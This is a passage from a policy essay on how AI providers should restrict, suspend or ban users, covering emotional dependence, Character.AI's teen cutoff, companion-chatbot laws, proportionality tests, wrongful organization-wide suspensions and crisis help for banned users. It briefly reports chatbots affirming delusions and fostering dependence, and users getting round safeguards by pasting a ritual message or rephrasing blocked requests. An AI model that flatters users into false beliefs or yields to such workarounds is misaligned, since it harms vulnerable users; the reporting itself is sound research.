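Soft paternalism gives a provider good reason to help the man who stopped taking his medication on a chatbot's word, because he is acting on a false belief that the product helped create. The provider could stop the chatbot from discussing his medication except to correct what it told him and urge him to call his doctor. This reasoning does not support a permanent ban, since his judgment may recover. A diagnosis also does not prove that someone's judgment is impaired. A rule that restricted everyone who mentioned schizophrenia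 would punish people for being candid, including many who are managing the illness well.

Compulsion is a harder case because the user may want two incompatible things. Knox and colleagues give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Similarly, a student may want to keep chatting at 2 a.m. and also wish she didn't. A provider could let her set a nightly cut-off that takes a day to undo, much as many casinos let gamblers ban themselves. She would be limiting herself, so the objection to paternalism would be much weaker.

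That objection is strongest for emotional dependence without delusion. The widower may have thought about it and decided he would rather spend his evenings with a character who remembers his wife's name than at a club for retired people. His daughter may think this is bad for him, and she may be right, but adults are generally free to choose company their families dislike. A provider that cut him off would be enforcing its own view of a good life, and it knows much less about his life than his daughter does.

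Users' approval of a use does not prove that it is good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers allow that people may approve of flattery they would later regret, or may sincerely want to hand over some decisions, and add that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself.

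A provider also has a part in its users' dependence. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the companion app Replika charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that let users make their companion a "partner" or "spouse". About half its users were in romantic relationships with their companions. A company that earns money this way does not need the user's permission to stop encouraging dependence, just as a bartender does not need a drunk customer's permission to stop pouring. But a bartender who has served someone all night shouldn't then push him out into the snow, and a provider should likewise take on as much of the burden of the change as it can, instead of leaving it to the dependent user.

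The provider also has mixed financial motives. It earns more from a subscriber who can't stop using the product, but it could also remove an expensive or legally risky customer and say it was protecting them. It should therefore have to cite specific evidence of harm to that user.

### Changing the product first

The participants in Kirk's trial found the cooler versions just as helpful as the relationship-seeking ones, and over the weeks came to find them more engaging. A provider could therefore reduce attachment across its whole service without making it less useful. It wouldn't have to work out who was vulnerable, and nobody would lose access because they were wrongly flagged. But companies seem to have been moving in the opposite direction. Relationship-seeking behavior rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale across the 100 models the researchers tested, which were released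 from 2023 to 2025.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 so that it would discourage emotional reliance and stop affirming delusions. For example, if a user writes that they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model should encourage them to keep human relationships too. OpenAI estimated that replies that failed its standard on emotional reliance fell by about 80%. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Neither figure measures whether users became less dependent, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated.

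Redesign has not solved the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots with 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways associated with such spirals. Users can also work around a safer design. One person in Moore's study pasted a ritual message into conversation after conversation to preserve the chatbot's personality despite the safeguards.

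A redesign can hurt people who are already attached, as when Replika's users mourned companions that the company had abruptly changed. But a redesign usually leaves them with something to talk to, and the provider can introduce it gradually. A provider can also offer help without taking anything away from the user. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

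A provider should make its product safer before it limits an adult who has broken no rule. Limiting an individual user is easiest to defend when the safer design has failed for that user, a trained person has read the user's conversations, and the conversations show both serious harm and impaired judgment. If the user's judgment seems sound, the provider should offer a limit and let the user decide whether to accept it.

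### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Children have a weaker claim than adults to make risky choices for themselves, and Character.AI restricted all of its younger users at once. The service lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. Families sued the company, blaming its chatbots for teenagers' deaths. One teenage user, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself at 14.

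On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25. It planned to limit minors to two hours of chat a day at first and "ramp down" the limit over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. They could also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the change as taking effect on November 25.

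The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company attributed it to news reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. It acknowledged concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It was therefore responding to doubts about open-ended chat itself, as well as about sexual or violent content that a better filter might catch.

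To enforce the rule, the company had to identify users under 18. It estimated users' ages partly from the kinds of characters they chose. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) reports that it also planned to use their conversations and other activity on the platform. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the company would add outside services such as Persona, and might use facial recognition or government ID if those methods were not enough.

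All of these methods make mistakes. The software may classify an adult who likes cartoon characters as a child, or a 16-year-old who talks about mortgages as an adult. A news report quoted in Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from interacting with its chatbots* points out that face scans can't always tell whether someone is 17 or 18, that many children get around age checks, and that uploading ID raises privacy concerns. These privacy concerns are worse on an app where people have intimate conversations, because the ID links those conversations to a legal name.

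Even a low error rate would affect many people at this scale. If two million of the 20 million users were minors, and the checks misclassified 2% of adults and 5% of minors, 360,000 adults would lose open-ended chat until they proved their age, while 100,000 minors would keep it. These error rates are invented, but they show why an age check needs a quick way to correct mistakes. The harm from an error also depends on what the check triggers. For example, an adult whom OpenAI's age prediction misclassifies as a teenager can still chat.

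Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the age limit, while the planned age checks raised questions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of posts in online communities for users of AI companions, reports that several distraught users called the ban "absolute hell". The paper still describes the ban as a much-needed intervention, but argues that companies should design the way access ends to cause less distress. People who post about a loss are likely to be among those it hurt most, so the posts can't show how most of the teenagers felt.

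Character.AI gave its young users 27 days' notice, a falling daily limit and access to their old conversations. That is close to the 30 days' notice that American doctors conventionally give patients they stop treating, and better than an overnight shutdown. But the company had marketed its product as "AI that feels alive" and let children become attached to it before deciding that open-ended chat was unsuitable for them. If it had decided this before admitting them, far fewer children would have lost something they were attached to.

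### Laws on dependence

China has gone furthest in making dependence a provider's legal responsibility. At the end of 2025, it published a draft regulation that Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe as targeting addiction and other psychological harm from AI companions and chatbots. The final rules came out on April 10, 2026, according to CGTN (2026), and took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

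Just Security describes the main duties. Providers may not cater to users so much that they cause emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They must warn users about overdependence and remind anyone who has used the service continuously for two hours to take a break. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent to provide other humanlike services to children under 14. Providers must also give minors a special mode with time limits and alerts for their guardians.

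American states require less. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Both laws also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither requires a company to suspend an adult for being dependent.

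These laws mostly regulate the product, which fits the evidence that design can create attachment. Their timed reminders fit less well with what *Always Want to Use it for Everything* found about session length. Someone who opens a companion app 60 times a day for five minutes at a time might never see a reminder, while someone who spends an afternoon planning a wedding with it would.

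## Matching the measure to the risk

The break reminders that New York and California require are about as mild as a measure can be, and a ban on the person is the most severe one a provider has. To choose between such extremes, a provider can borrow proportionality, a test that European courts use when a government limits someone's rights.

### The four steps

Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, traces the idea back to Aristotle and to Magna Carta, which in 1215 limited fines for trivial offenses. German administrative lawyers later turned it into a structured test, and the European courts adopted it. Robert Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, set out the British version in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013). The government had shut one Iranian bank out of London's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear program, and the court had to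 decide whether that was proportionate. It asked about four things:

1. Legitimate aim: is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Necessity: could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
4. Balance: does the harm to the people affected outweigh the importance of the objective, to the extent that the measure will help achieve it?

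British courts apply the proportionality test to public authorities, not private companies. But Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the online services it covers to enforce their terms proportionately. A provider outside its scope can adopt the test voluntarily.

Suppose a provider is considering banning a woman after its software flagged her for asking 12 times for exploit code, which uses a flaw in a system to break into it. She says hospitals pay her to test their security.

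Protecting hospitals from break-ins is a legitimate aim, but it has to be the provider's real reason for cutting off the user. If the company wants to drop her because she costs more to serve than she pays, the rest of the analysis is worthless.

Suitability is easy to satisfy. A measure passes if it logically furthers the goal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). Banning the user would pass even if she could get the same code from another model the same day.

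Most bans of this kind should fail on necessity. The provider could verify her job, or block exploit code and leave everything else open. In Bank Mellat, Reed repeated an American judge's warning that a court can almost always think of something slightly less drastic. So the provider should ask whether a milder measure would protect the hospitals well enough, but it need not try every conceivable alternative. If verification takes two days, the provider can block exploit code in the meantime.

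A ban can still be wrong when nothing milder would work. Reed cites the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who noted that only the balancing step takes full account of how badly a measure hurts people, because the other steps start from the measure's purpose. If the provider had no way to verify the woman's job and banned her, she might lose the contract and the hospitals might lose their tester, while a thief could get similar code from a model anyone can download. The ban would then do more harm than good. If no other model could write the code and the code could shut down ventilators, the balance would favor the ban.

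Judges who use the same test can reach different answers. All the judges in Bank Mellat accepted the four questions, but they split on the result, and the majority ruled for the bank. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) describes a 2025 case about sanctions on the businessman Eugene Shvidler, in which four judges restated the test and upheld the sanctions over one dissent. Still, a provider that uses the test has to name the milder measures it considered and explain why it rejected them.

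No provider can do this separately for millions of accounts. Human rights law lets a state adopt a general rule for a defined situation, even if the rule produces some hard cases. According to Reed, the European Court of Human Rights gives a state more leeway when it can see that the national authorities considered proportionality carefully. By analogy, a provider could automatically ban every account that uploads a known image of child sexual abuse, if someone had thought through the likely errors beforehand. A threshold that an engineer picked to keep the review queue short deserves less deference.

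### What milder measures can prevent

A warning works on people who misunderstood a rule or who value their account. It does little to stop a determined fraudster, and may prompt him to move his work elsewhere before the provider has traced his other accounts. But a clear warning also produces evidence, because someone who keeps breaking the rule after one can no longer plausibly claim to have made a mistake.

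Blocking a topic leaves the rest of the service intact, so a false alarm does the user little harm, but users can get around the block by rephrasing their requests. Blocking a tool is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on recognizing each bad request. For example, a user without access to the image generator can't use it to make a fake nude of a classmate, however he words the prompt.

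A provider can also send a user's questions to a more cautious model. OpenAI began doing this with some sensitive conversations in September 2025, moving them from ChatGPT's default model to one that reasons for longer. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed a similar option, adjusting a user's safety settings, alongside warnings and suspension. If the substitute model is also less capable, it may be unable to write advanced malware even when a user tricks it into trying. The user can continue the conversation but may get worse answers without knowing why unless the provider discloses the switch.

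Rate limits work against bulk misuse by capping how much someone can use the service in a given period. A spammer limited to 50 messages a day needs 400 days to produce 20,000 fake reviews. With 400 accounts he needs only one day, so the provider also has to link the accounts. A rate limit doesn't stop someone who needs a single dangerous answer, and it badly hurts a translator who works with the model all day.

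In fields such as security research and biology, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker, a provider can ask users to prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A credential makes an honest purpose more likely, but it can't show how someone will use a particular answer. Verified accounts are also more valuable to thieves, and students and self-taught researchers may have no credential to show.

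Identity checks can also exclude people for the wrong reason. Tech Times' *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. But a company that restricts service by location risks excluding people because of their citizenship if it asks for a document that proves citizenship. An electricity bill would be better evidence of where someone lives.

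A fixed-term suspension suits harm that comes from a passing state, such as rage after a breakup, and it backs up an earlier warning. It won't reform a professional criminal, who can wait it out. A suspension during an investigation serves a different purpose and should end when the investigation does, even if that is sooner than the provider expected.

### When Claude ends a conversation

Since August 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have been able to end a conversation in Anthropic's consumer chat apps, a milder measure than any suspension. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the main purpose is to protect the model. The company is highly uncertain whether its models have interests that matter morally, but it regards letting them leave distressing exchanges as a precaution with little downside. When testers gave Opus 4 this ability in simulated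 conversations, it tended to end harmful ones, mostly when users persisted with abuse or harmful requests after repeated refusals.

Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and no productive exchange seems possible, or when the user asks it to. The user can't send anything more in that conversation but can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so a long conversation isn't lost for good. Other chats on the account are unaffected.

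Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. If a man insults Claude for an hour and then writes that he has a loaded gun, Claude should therefore keep the conversation open. This is the right priority because abuse can be a sign of distress. However, the instruction protects people only when Claude notices the danger.

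Ending a chat is a weak defense against misuse, because someone looking for bomb instructions can open a new chat and try again. It also protects the model only partly, since an abusive user can do the same. But it burdens the user very little, which matters when the harm to the model may not be real.

Anthropic has since prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The rule took effect on November 12, 2026, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and testing, according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*. Sood (2026) reports in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending conversations, and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans. Anthropic's terms would still let it ban someone for a breach. But taking a paid service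 away from a person solely for cruelty to a model would be hard to justify, given how uncertain the company is about the model's welfare. Goa also reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't check that this remains rare.

### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content". Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could see that it is illegal without any real analysis. The platform must warn the user first, and may suspend them only "for a reasonable period of time".

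The platform must judge each case separately and weigh at least four circumstances:

- how many illegal items the user posted in a given period
- what share of the user's posts they made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the user intended, where the platform can tell

A platform's terms must explain its policy on suspending users for misuse, with examples of what it considers when deciding whether someone has misused the service and how long to suspend them. Similar rules apply to people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. After a warning, the platform must stop processing their complaints for a time.

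Article 23 probably covers little of what people do with a chatbot. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public, and a private request for a bomb recipe is not spread to the public. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of the Claude.ai service as within the Act's scope. The article also does not forbid permanent bans. The Act's preamble lets platforms set stricter measures for manifestly illegal content related to serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, and act against other breaches of their terms.

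The factors are useful even where the article does not apply, especially the distinction between the number of violations and their share of the total. Suppose a provider's software wrongly flags one message in 10,000. A company whose staff send 200,000 messages a month will collect 20 false flags a month, while a person who sends 500 will get about one every 20 months. A rule that suspends any account after ten flags would suspend the company in about two weeks, even though its staff had done nothing wrong. Looking at the share of flagged messages would prevent that mistake, but the provider also needs the number, because the share alone could be too low to reveal a swindler who hides 50 scam letters among 50,000 harmless requests.

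### Measures that hit too widely

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that staff relied on their past conversations with Claude and its connections to their other software, and that the email they received did not identify the rule they had supposedly broken. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. The suspension was a false positive, which the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) attributes to automated safeguards.

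An anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar case that month. According to alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, about 70 colleagues woke up to suspension emails. Each email seemed to concern one person, so the employee searched their own recent activity for a cause before learning that everyone had received an email. The company also had a separate API account, which lets its own software send requests to Claude. That account kept working and the company was still billed for it, but administrators could no longer log in to see its usage.

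If this account is accurate, the suspension was too broad if Anthropic suspected one employee, since it locked out dozens of innocent ones, and too narrow if Anthropic suspected the whole company, which could keep sending requests through a channel left open.

A provider is justified in suspending a whole organization if the organization is a sham, such as a shell company that resells access to banned users, or if a thief has taken over the administrator's account. It may also have to suspend everyone briefly when the danger is grave and it can't tell which member is responsible. Otherwise it should suspend only the member responsible and inform the administrator. Employees generally can't see each other's chats, so suspending all of them would punish people who couldn't have prevented the misconduct. Operators can help by attaching a different code to each user's requests. The provider of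 the tutoring app's model could then block one pupil out of ten thousand without learning the pupil's name.

A ban can also spread to services that have nothing to do with AI. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a programmer who had lost a Claude account was glad that the ban came only from Anthropic, because another company that sells the programmer similar tools also supplies their email, photo storage, documents and phone operating system.

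In 2021, Google's software flagged photos that a San Francisco father had taken of his toddler for a doctor, and Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that he lost his email, contacts, photos and phone number, and that Google did not restore the account after the police cleared him.

A provider should extend a ban to another service only if the evidence is relevant to that service too. Using a stolen payment card is relevant to anything else the user might buy, but tricking a chatbot into writing malware has no obvious connection to the user's family photos. Suspected child abuse images are a harder case, because people can share them by email. Even then, the provider could block outgoing messages during the investigation and let the user read incoming ones, which may include the codes needed to log in to a bank.

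### Permanent bans and ways back

Permanent bans are easy to administer and spare the provider from trusting someone who has already deceived it. For the gravest misuse, such as making sexual images of children, a provider can reasonably refuse ever to deal with the person again. But many people change, and a 19-year-old who used a chatbot to write insults about a teacher may have no wish to do so at 30. To enforce lifelong bans, the provider must also keep identifying data about banned people for life, including those it banned by mistake.

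The formula for deciding whether to ban someone can also help set the ban's length. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a user is dangerous at 40% on the day of the ban and expect it to halve each year. If the harm a ban would prevent is four times the harm it would do to an innocent user, the ban is justified only while that chance is above 20%, so it should end after one year. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the threshold is 1%, and the ban should last a little over five years. These numbers are invented, and real risk may not fall so steadily, but graver threats justify longer bans even when the evidence is equally strong.

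A provider learns almost nothing about a user it has banned. Five quiet years may mean that the person has changed, or that they have been using another company's model. A trial return would show the provider how the person behaves now. The provider could restore ordinary chat but withhold the misused tool for six months, then restore that too if nothing has gone wrong. John Weaver did something similar when he agreed to keep treating Brenda Payton on conditions. She broke them, which gave him better grounds for ending her treatment.

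Unlike a user who appeals, one who asks to return can accept that the ban was right. If a provider offers only appeals, a guilty user who wants another chance has a reason to lie. Publishing a date when banned users can apply to return might also persuade some of them to wait instead of opening a second account, though it probably wouldn't deter fraudsters.

### Three invented cases

| User | Measure chosen | Next milder measure | Why the milder one fails |
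|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist with 31 flags for questions about bombs among 4,000 messages | Block on bomb-making details, with everything else left open | Warning | He may heed it sincerely and still collect answers that add up to instructions |
| Fraudster on his ninth account, each opened with a stolen card | Ban on the person | Ban on the account | He replaced each of the last eight within a day |
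| Man who had the model write and email 200 abusive messages to his former girlfriend, half of them after a warning | Suspension for 90 days, then return without the email connection | Block on requests that name her | He can call her "my ex" and continue |

Less than 1% of the novelist's messages are flagged, and a reviewer finds that the flagged ones all come from work on one chapter. He loses very little from the block, because his readers don't need a bomb that works. Suspending him would add no protection beyond what the block gives. If he asked when the guards change shift at a real courthouse, the provider would have to reconsider whether he was writing a novel.

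A fraudster has no innocent use to protect, so banning him is easy to justify. The difficulty is identifying him without also banning a roommate who shares his laptop. The provider should let the roommate show that their account belongs to them, for example with a bank card in their name.

A suspension can't stop the third man from writing to his former girlfriend himself, but it can stop the provider's product from helping him. A block on her name would not do even that. If the messages threatened her life, the provider would have to consider calling the police, whatever it did about the account. Some people would ban him outright, which is defensible after 200 messages. The argument for a 90-day suspension is that he also uses the model for his work as a bookkeeper, and that removing the email connection ends the easiest way of doing harm. If he starts again after he returns, the provider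 should ban him, since it will already have tried the milder measure.

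## What must stay available in an emergency

Even a proportionate suspension can begin when the user urgently needs help. The man suspended for 90 days over his messages to a former girlfriend might try to log in that night because he is thinking of killing himself. American hospitals have had to plan for emergency patients they would rather turn away since 1986, when Congress passed the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA).

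### How the emergency treatment act works

Congress wanted to stop hospitals from turning away people who could not pay. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026) quotes a House committee that was "greatly concerned" about reports of emergency rooms refusing uninsured patients.

The act covers hospitals that take part in Medicare and have an emergency department. Under CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix V* (2019), the federal guidelines for inspectors, a department counts as an emergency department if the state licenses it as one, the hospital presents it to the public as a place for urgent emergency care, or at least a third of its visits in the previous year were for urgent treatment of emergencies.

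Under the act, published in the Social Security Administration's *Examination and Treatment for Emergency Medical Conditions and Women in Labor*, the hospital must first examine anyone who comes to the emergency department and asks for treatment, to find out whether they have an emergency medical condition. An emergency medical condition means acute symptoms so severe that, without immediate care, the person's health could be in serious jeopardy or a bodily function or organ could be seriously harmed. CMS lists suicidal thoughts among the complaints that may signal such a condition. The hospital may not delay the examination to ask how the patient will pay.

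If the patient has an emergency condition, the hospital must stabilize it or arrange a proper transfer. Stabilizing means treating the patient until moving them is unlikely to make the condition materially worse, even if it isn't cured. If the patient refuses treatment, the hospital has met its duty if it offered the treatment and explained the risks.

Sending a patient home counts as a transfer. A hospital may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks for it in writing, knowing the risks and the hospital's duties, or if a doctor certifies that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. The receiving hospital must have room and have agreed to take the patient. The first hospital must send the medical records, use qualified staff and suitable equipment, and do what it can to reduce the danger. According to *Pregnancy Complications After Dobbs*, the Supreme Court has held that the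 hospital's motive for the transfer does not matter.

The act sets fines of up to $50,000 for each negligent violation, or $25,000 for a hospital with fewer than 100 beds. Those limits have since risen, and a doctor can now owe up to $119,942. A hospital can also lose its Medicare agreement, and an injured patient has two years to sue it. Investigations start with complaints, so officials may never hear about a patient who leaves without complaining. But hospitals must log everyone who comes to the emergency department for treatment and record whether they got it, and inspectors use the log to look for other possible violations.

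### Patients the hospital has banned

A hospital must screen even a patient it has otherwise banned, according to ECRI's *Non medical discharge of hospital inpatients*. An expert in Relias Media's *EMTALA Q & A* says the hospital must screen someone again if they return within the hour, even if the first visit revealed no emergency.

Hospitals have been fined for failing to screen or stabilize aggressive patients. *Medical Malpractice in the Waiting Room* describes a South Carolina patient who arrived after an assault and became combative. Security guards told his mother they would call the police unless she took him away. He left without an examination, and the hospital was fined. *Civil Monetary Penalties from Violations* found penalties in cases where hospitals discharged aggressive patients to jail. Police custody may be the right outcome, but the hospital must still screen and stabilize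 the patient.

*Safety preempted* presents a harder case, in which a patient has been stalking an emergency doctor for months. He has come to the department 15 times in six months with vague complaints, and extensive tests have found nothing. Another visit is likely to be a false alarm too, but he could still have a heart attack. A restraining order could require him to stay away from the doctor, while the act entitles him to an examination whenever he asks for one. If another doctor is on duty, that doctor could examine him with a guard present, which would respect both the order and the act.

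The duty is strict but narrow. Once the hospital finds no emergency or stabilizes the patient, it can discharge them and keep them out of its other clinics. The duty also normally ends when the hospital formally admits the patient in good faith to stabilize them, according to *Does EMTALA Really End When a Hospital Admits an ED Patient?*. But one federal appeals court held in Moses v. Providence Hospital that discharging an inpatient who is still unstable could violate the act, as the Congressional Research Service's *EMTALA* (2010) explains.

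A person can have a right to emergency care without a right to remain a patient. An AI provider could draw the same distinction by helping a banned user through a crisis without restoring their account.

### Screening, stabilizing and transferring online

Before a restriction takes effect, a provider can use software to check the account's recent messages for signs of suicidal intent. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to Anthropic's 63,000 bans a day, about 95 would fall on someone who had recently shown such signs. The true number may be lower, since many banned accounts probably belong to spammers. Software that caught 90% of those 95 cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other bans would send reviewers about 700 cases a day. At ten minutes each, 15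 people working eight-hour shifts could read them all.

After a flag, a reviewer should ask whether the ban can wait a few hours, or whether the provider can block the dangerous function immediately and leave one conversation open. If the user has been running a payment scam, for example, the provider can block his files and tools but still let him talk to the AI. The flag should not cancel the ban, because anyone could then escape one by mentioning suicide.

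A provider needs to take particular care when a user discloses a crisis. Claude is instructed to stay in a conversation with a user at imminent risk, but this achieves little if a separate enforcement system closes the account partway through. OpenAI's procedure for immediate bans does not mention checking first whether the user is in crisis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argues that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself be harmful.

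Although a chatbot cannot stabilize someone medically, it can ask whether they are safe right now, refuse to discuss methods, suggest that they move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves, and help them write to a friend. Laypeople learn to do much the same in crisis training. QPR, a common program, teaches them to question someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it.

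The simplest way to transfer a locked-out user is to list local crisis contacts on the lockout screen. This is a poor transfer by the standards of the emergency act, because nobody has agreed to take the person. Clinicians prefer a warm handoff, in which one helper introduces the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research finding that warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A provider could offer a button that opens a chat with a crisis counselor and, if the user agrees, passes on a short summary so that the user doesn't have to explain their situation again. The provider would need an agreement with a helpline that had enough staff to answer.

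Banned users can still write to the provider, and someone in despair may well say so in an appeal. A provider should check appeals for signs of crisis as soon as they arrive, since the ordinary reply may take days.

### What providers and California promise

Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm describes software in the company's consumer app that looks for suicidal thoughts, including in fiction and in questions about how to help someone else. When the software finds them, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's region. Anthropic's help page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, assures users that opening these resources has no consequences for their account, which matters because people may hide suicidal thoughts if they fear a ban. The page also links to a public directory of helplines and to a free tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting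 through a crisis. The tool requires no account, so Anthropic could easily add both links to its ban screen.

Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a published statement of the principles the model should follow. It includes a few protections that operators cannot remove. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. The operator of a tutoring app therefore can't instruct Claude to ignore a suicidal pupil.

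OpenAI can alert someone the user knows. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a feature in May that lets an adult user name another adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that leaves out what the user wrote. OpenAI also sends alerts to parents with linked accounts, and since July these have included notice when it bans their child for violating its rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

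California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) makes part of this law. A company must prevent a companion chatbot from "engaging with users" unless the company maintains a protocol for suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish its details. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service.

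| Measure | What triggers it | What it offers a user who is already banned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's protocol | Messages in the Claude app | No specific promise; internal procedures for reports from other people might apply |
| Claude's constitution | A conversation with Claude | Nothing, because Claude no longer replies |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact | A conversation about self-harm | No stated protection |
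| OpenAI's alerts to parents | A teenager's distress, or a ban over violence | A parent may learn of a ban over violence |
| SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts expressed by a user | No express duty |

None of these measures promises crisis help to a banned user. SB 243 requires a company that lacks a protocol to stop its chatbot from engaging with users, and banning a suicidal user also stops the chatbot from engaging with them. OpenAI's notice to parents comes closest to a safeguard after a ban, but it concerns danger to others, as calls to the police do, and it reaches only families who have linked their accounts.

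The gap is wider for people who use an operator's product. Anthropic's detection software runs in Anthropic's own consumer app, so a companion app built on Claude needs its own crisis referrals. If Anthropic suspends that app, every user may lose the chatbot and its referrals at once. The operator should keep a page of crisis contacts that works without the model.

### How people experience abrupt refusals

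Research on abrupt endings mostly concerns refusals within a conversation, which are milder than bans. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. Users described feeling shame, anger and betrayal when a chatbot that had seemed warm suddenly refused to continue. One said it felt like losing a friend. Some later decided the refusal had been right, including a man who said he wished he had sought help sooner.

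Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, both close to neutral. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, though one worried that a crisis number alone could make users feel "the AI is hanging up on them." The sample was small and self-selected, only 13 of the users had encountered a refusal themselves, and the examples came mainly from complaints online. The study shows that refusals can hurt, but not how often they do or whether they make suicide more likely.

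Ni and Yang call this kind of injury Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. Their proposed remedy, the Compassionate Completion Standard, replaces a sudden stop with a series of steps. The chatbot explains its limits before any crisis begins. When it detects danger, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings and explains in plain words which safety rule applies. It offers two to four safe options, such as a breathing exercise or a message to a friend. It makes clear that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault. Then it helps the user plan the next step, checks that they agree, and explains how to resume the conversation later.

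The standard is untested, and Ni and Yang present it as a hypothesis. They call for randomized trials, partly because the extra steps might prolong a dangerous conversation. They draw on theories of attachment and psychotherapy and on reports from users. One of them founded a company that works on AI and mental health. The steps are sensible, but a provider would have to rewrite the last one for a banned user, who can't simply come back.

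Keeping the conversation open does not guarantee good help either. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Almost every chatbot recommended help in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending it at the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through nearly all ten.

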